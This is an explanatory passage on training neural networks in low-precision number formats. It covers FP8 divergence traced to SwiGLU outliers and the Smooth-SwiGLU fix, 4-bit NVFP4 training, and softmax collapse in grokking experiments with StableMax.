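Training a model in low precision is harder than converting a finished one, because errors made during training can build up. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with FP8 matrix multiplications. Training went well for about 200 billion tokens, and then the loss diverged from that of a BF16 run. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too soon to reveal the problem.

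The run used delayed scaling, which sets the scaling factor for each array from its largest values in previous steps. This saves time but relies on the next step being similar to the last few. Suppose the recent maximum is 100, so the software multiplies values by 4.48 to use the full E4M3 range, which ends at 448. If a value of 1,000 then appears, it becomes 4,480, the software cuts it to 448, and the next layer receives 100 instead of 1,000.

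Fishman and colleagues traced the sudden large values to SwiGLU, the feed-forward block that also produces massive activations. Each SwiGLU unit multiplies w₁ · x by SiLU(w₂ · x), so its output can grow quadratically with the input, and this growth is strongest when the weight vectors w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction. In a channel that produced outliers, the correlation between w₁ and w₂ was low at first but rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion training tokens, around the time of the failure, while both vectors grew longer.

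They also offer a proof that weight decay drives the two vectors to become equal or opposite once the unit's inputs are large. When training converges, the vectors satisfy w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁ for some symmetric matrix A, so A²w₁ = w₁. They conclude that w₁ is an eigenvector of A, but this doesn't follow if A has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. For example, a unit trained to multiply two unrelated inputs can settle with w₁ and w₂ at right angles. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, and the measured correlations are better evidence for alignment than the proof.

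To test whether low precision at this point caused the divergence, Fishman and colleagues kept only the output of SwiGLU in BF16.

| Configuration | Speed compared with BF16 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughout | 37% faster | Diverged |
| FP8 with SwiGLU output in BF16 | 27% faster | Converged |
| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | 34% faster | Converged |

The second row shows that FP8 worked everywhere else in the model. The fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, multiplies each channel of the SwiGLU output by its own factor before conversion to FP8 and divides by the same factor after the next layer. The factors cancel in exact arithmetic, so the function stays the same. With Smooth-SwiGLU, perplexity on WikiText was 5.55, compared with 5.59 for BF16.

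Smooth-SwiGLU succeeds even though it still stores the output with the coarse mantissa of FP8, so ordinary rounding can't have been the main problem. More likely, spikes exceeded the range that delayed scaling had set. Smooth-SwiGLU computes a separate scaling factor for each channel and bases it on current values instead of past ones, and the experiment doesn't show which of these two changes matters more.

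Scaling factors based on current values alone may not be enough to keep FP8 training stable. *Apertus* (2025) used them when it switched its 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26% faster and the loss rose by only about 0.01, but after another 300 billion tokens the loss rose much more, and the team went back to the earlier format. In later work, the team made FP8 training more stable by changing the order of the normalisation layers, which greatly reduced the outliers.

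Long FP8 training runs can succeed. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model, Ling-1T, whose loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 baseline over 900 billion tokens. Its developers gave every block of 128 activations its own scaling factor, so an outlier could affect at most 127 others. They also normalised queries and keys to stop outliers from spreading between layers.

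Another approach is to change the function that produces the spikes. *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function meant to limit output growth, and reports competitive results for models with 7.9 and 124 billion parameters.

### Training in four bits

The usual 4-bit floating-point format, E2M1, can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In NVFP4, a format for recent Nvidia chips, each block of 16 such numbers shares a scaling factor stored in E4M3. If the largest value in a block is 1,000, the factor is about 167, and every value below about 42 becomes zero. This threshold is more than ten times the one in the int8 example, but the loss affects only the 15 other values in the block.

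In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues trained language models mostly in 4 bits on up to 200 billion tokens. They rounded gradients stochastically, that is, up or down at random. A value of 0.1, for instance, becomes 0.5 with a probability of 20% and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Rounding to the nearest value would always turn 0.1 into 0, and small gradients would have no effect.

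Large values remain a problem in this format. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked outliers throughout training and found that they begin as brief spikes in changing places and later settle in a few "hot channels". They traced the outliers to softmax, SwiGLU and the gates in linear attention (a variant of attention that needs less computation). In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, treating the hot channels separately and protecting the most sensitive attention operations reduced the loss gap between NVFP4 and BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58%.

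The remedy for FP8 doesn't fully carry over to FP4. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) combined Smooth-SwiGLU with stochastic rounding and an extra scaling factor for each array, but the gap to BF16 still grew with model size. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tested models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and found that some layers must stay in higher precision to recover the lost accuracy.

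This last result shows that the loss comes from the arithmetic, but it does not show that large individual values cause it. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes a disagreement about the cause. Some work attributes the loss mainly to outliers, while the work on Metis, a 2025 method, attributes it to spectral anisotropy, meaning that a matrix stretches vectors far more in a few directions than in the rest. Such a matrix need not contain any unusually large entry, because the strong stretching in one direction can come from many entries together, so a method that only looks for outliers could miss the problem.

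### A loss rounded to zero

Low precision can also stop learning in a very small network, even when the numbers hardly seem large. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The main task was to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A network trained on only 40% of the possible pairs normally needs weight decay or something similar to grok. Without it, the network gets every training example right but stays at chance on the remaining pairs.

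They attribute this to rounding in the softmax of the training loss. Suppose there are two classes and the logit of the correct one is larger by g. After subtraction of the largest logit, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−g))

When exp(−g) is small enough, adding it to 1 gives exactly 1, so the loss is zero. The gradient for the correct logit, p − 1, is also zero. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse". The gap g at which it happens depends on the number format.

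| Format of the softmax | Numbers that vanish when added to 1 | Gap g at which the loss becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | below 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| float32 | below 0.00000006 | 16.6 |
| float64 | below 0.0000000000000001 | 36.7 |

The gap reaches such values because, once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change any answer. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling up the weights has the same effect. Prieto and colleagues found that the weight updates increasingly pointed in the same direction as the existing weights, with the cosine similarity reaching 0.9 in the output layers.

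Changing the precision of the softmax gave the clearest evidence. On training sets of intermediate size, networks began to generalise, then stopped when the collapse set in. The collapse came later and test accuracy rose higher with float64 than with float32, while with float16 the collapse came earlier and accuracy was lower. All three versions compute the same function in exact arithmetic, so the difference must come from rounding. Higher precision only delays the collapse, because the growth that leads to it continues. When trained on only 40% of the pairs, the network didn't grok even with float64.

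In a second test, Prieto and colleagues tried to induce the effect artificially. They took a network that was learning to generalise and removed the gradient for the correct class from epoch 6,000 onwards. Learning stopped, much as it does in a real collapse. However, they removed the gradient by multiplying the correct logit by zero, which can also change the probabilities and gradients of the other classes, so the test may not isolate the effect of the missing gradient.

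They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With logits of 10 and −10, softmax in float32 gives the first class a probability of exactly 1. The new function, StableMax, gives it 11/(11 + 1/11), or 0.992, which leaves a usable gradient. Networks trained with StableMax grokked without weight decay, including on the 40% training set. Their weights grew considerably as they grokked, which counts against the idea that grokking requires the weights to shrink. StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so these results alone would be weaker evidence than the comparison of formats.

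Another method stops the growth at its source. It removes the part of each gradient g that lies along the current weights θ:

g⊥ = g − ((θ · g)/(θ · θ)) θ

Networks trained in this way generalised almost as soon as they fitted the training data. Prieto and colleagues suggest that weight decay works for a similar reason, since it pulls the weights back along the same direction.

StableMax is a useful test of the explanation but a poor general replacement for softmax. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 69.3% to 65.9%. When GPT-2 small was trained on Wikipedia text, the correct next token was among its top five predictions 51.9% of the time with StableMax and 60.5% with softmax. The training made only one pass through that text, so the loss was very unlikely to get close to zero, and there was probably no collapse for StableMax to prevent.
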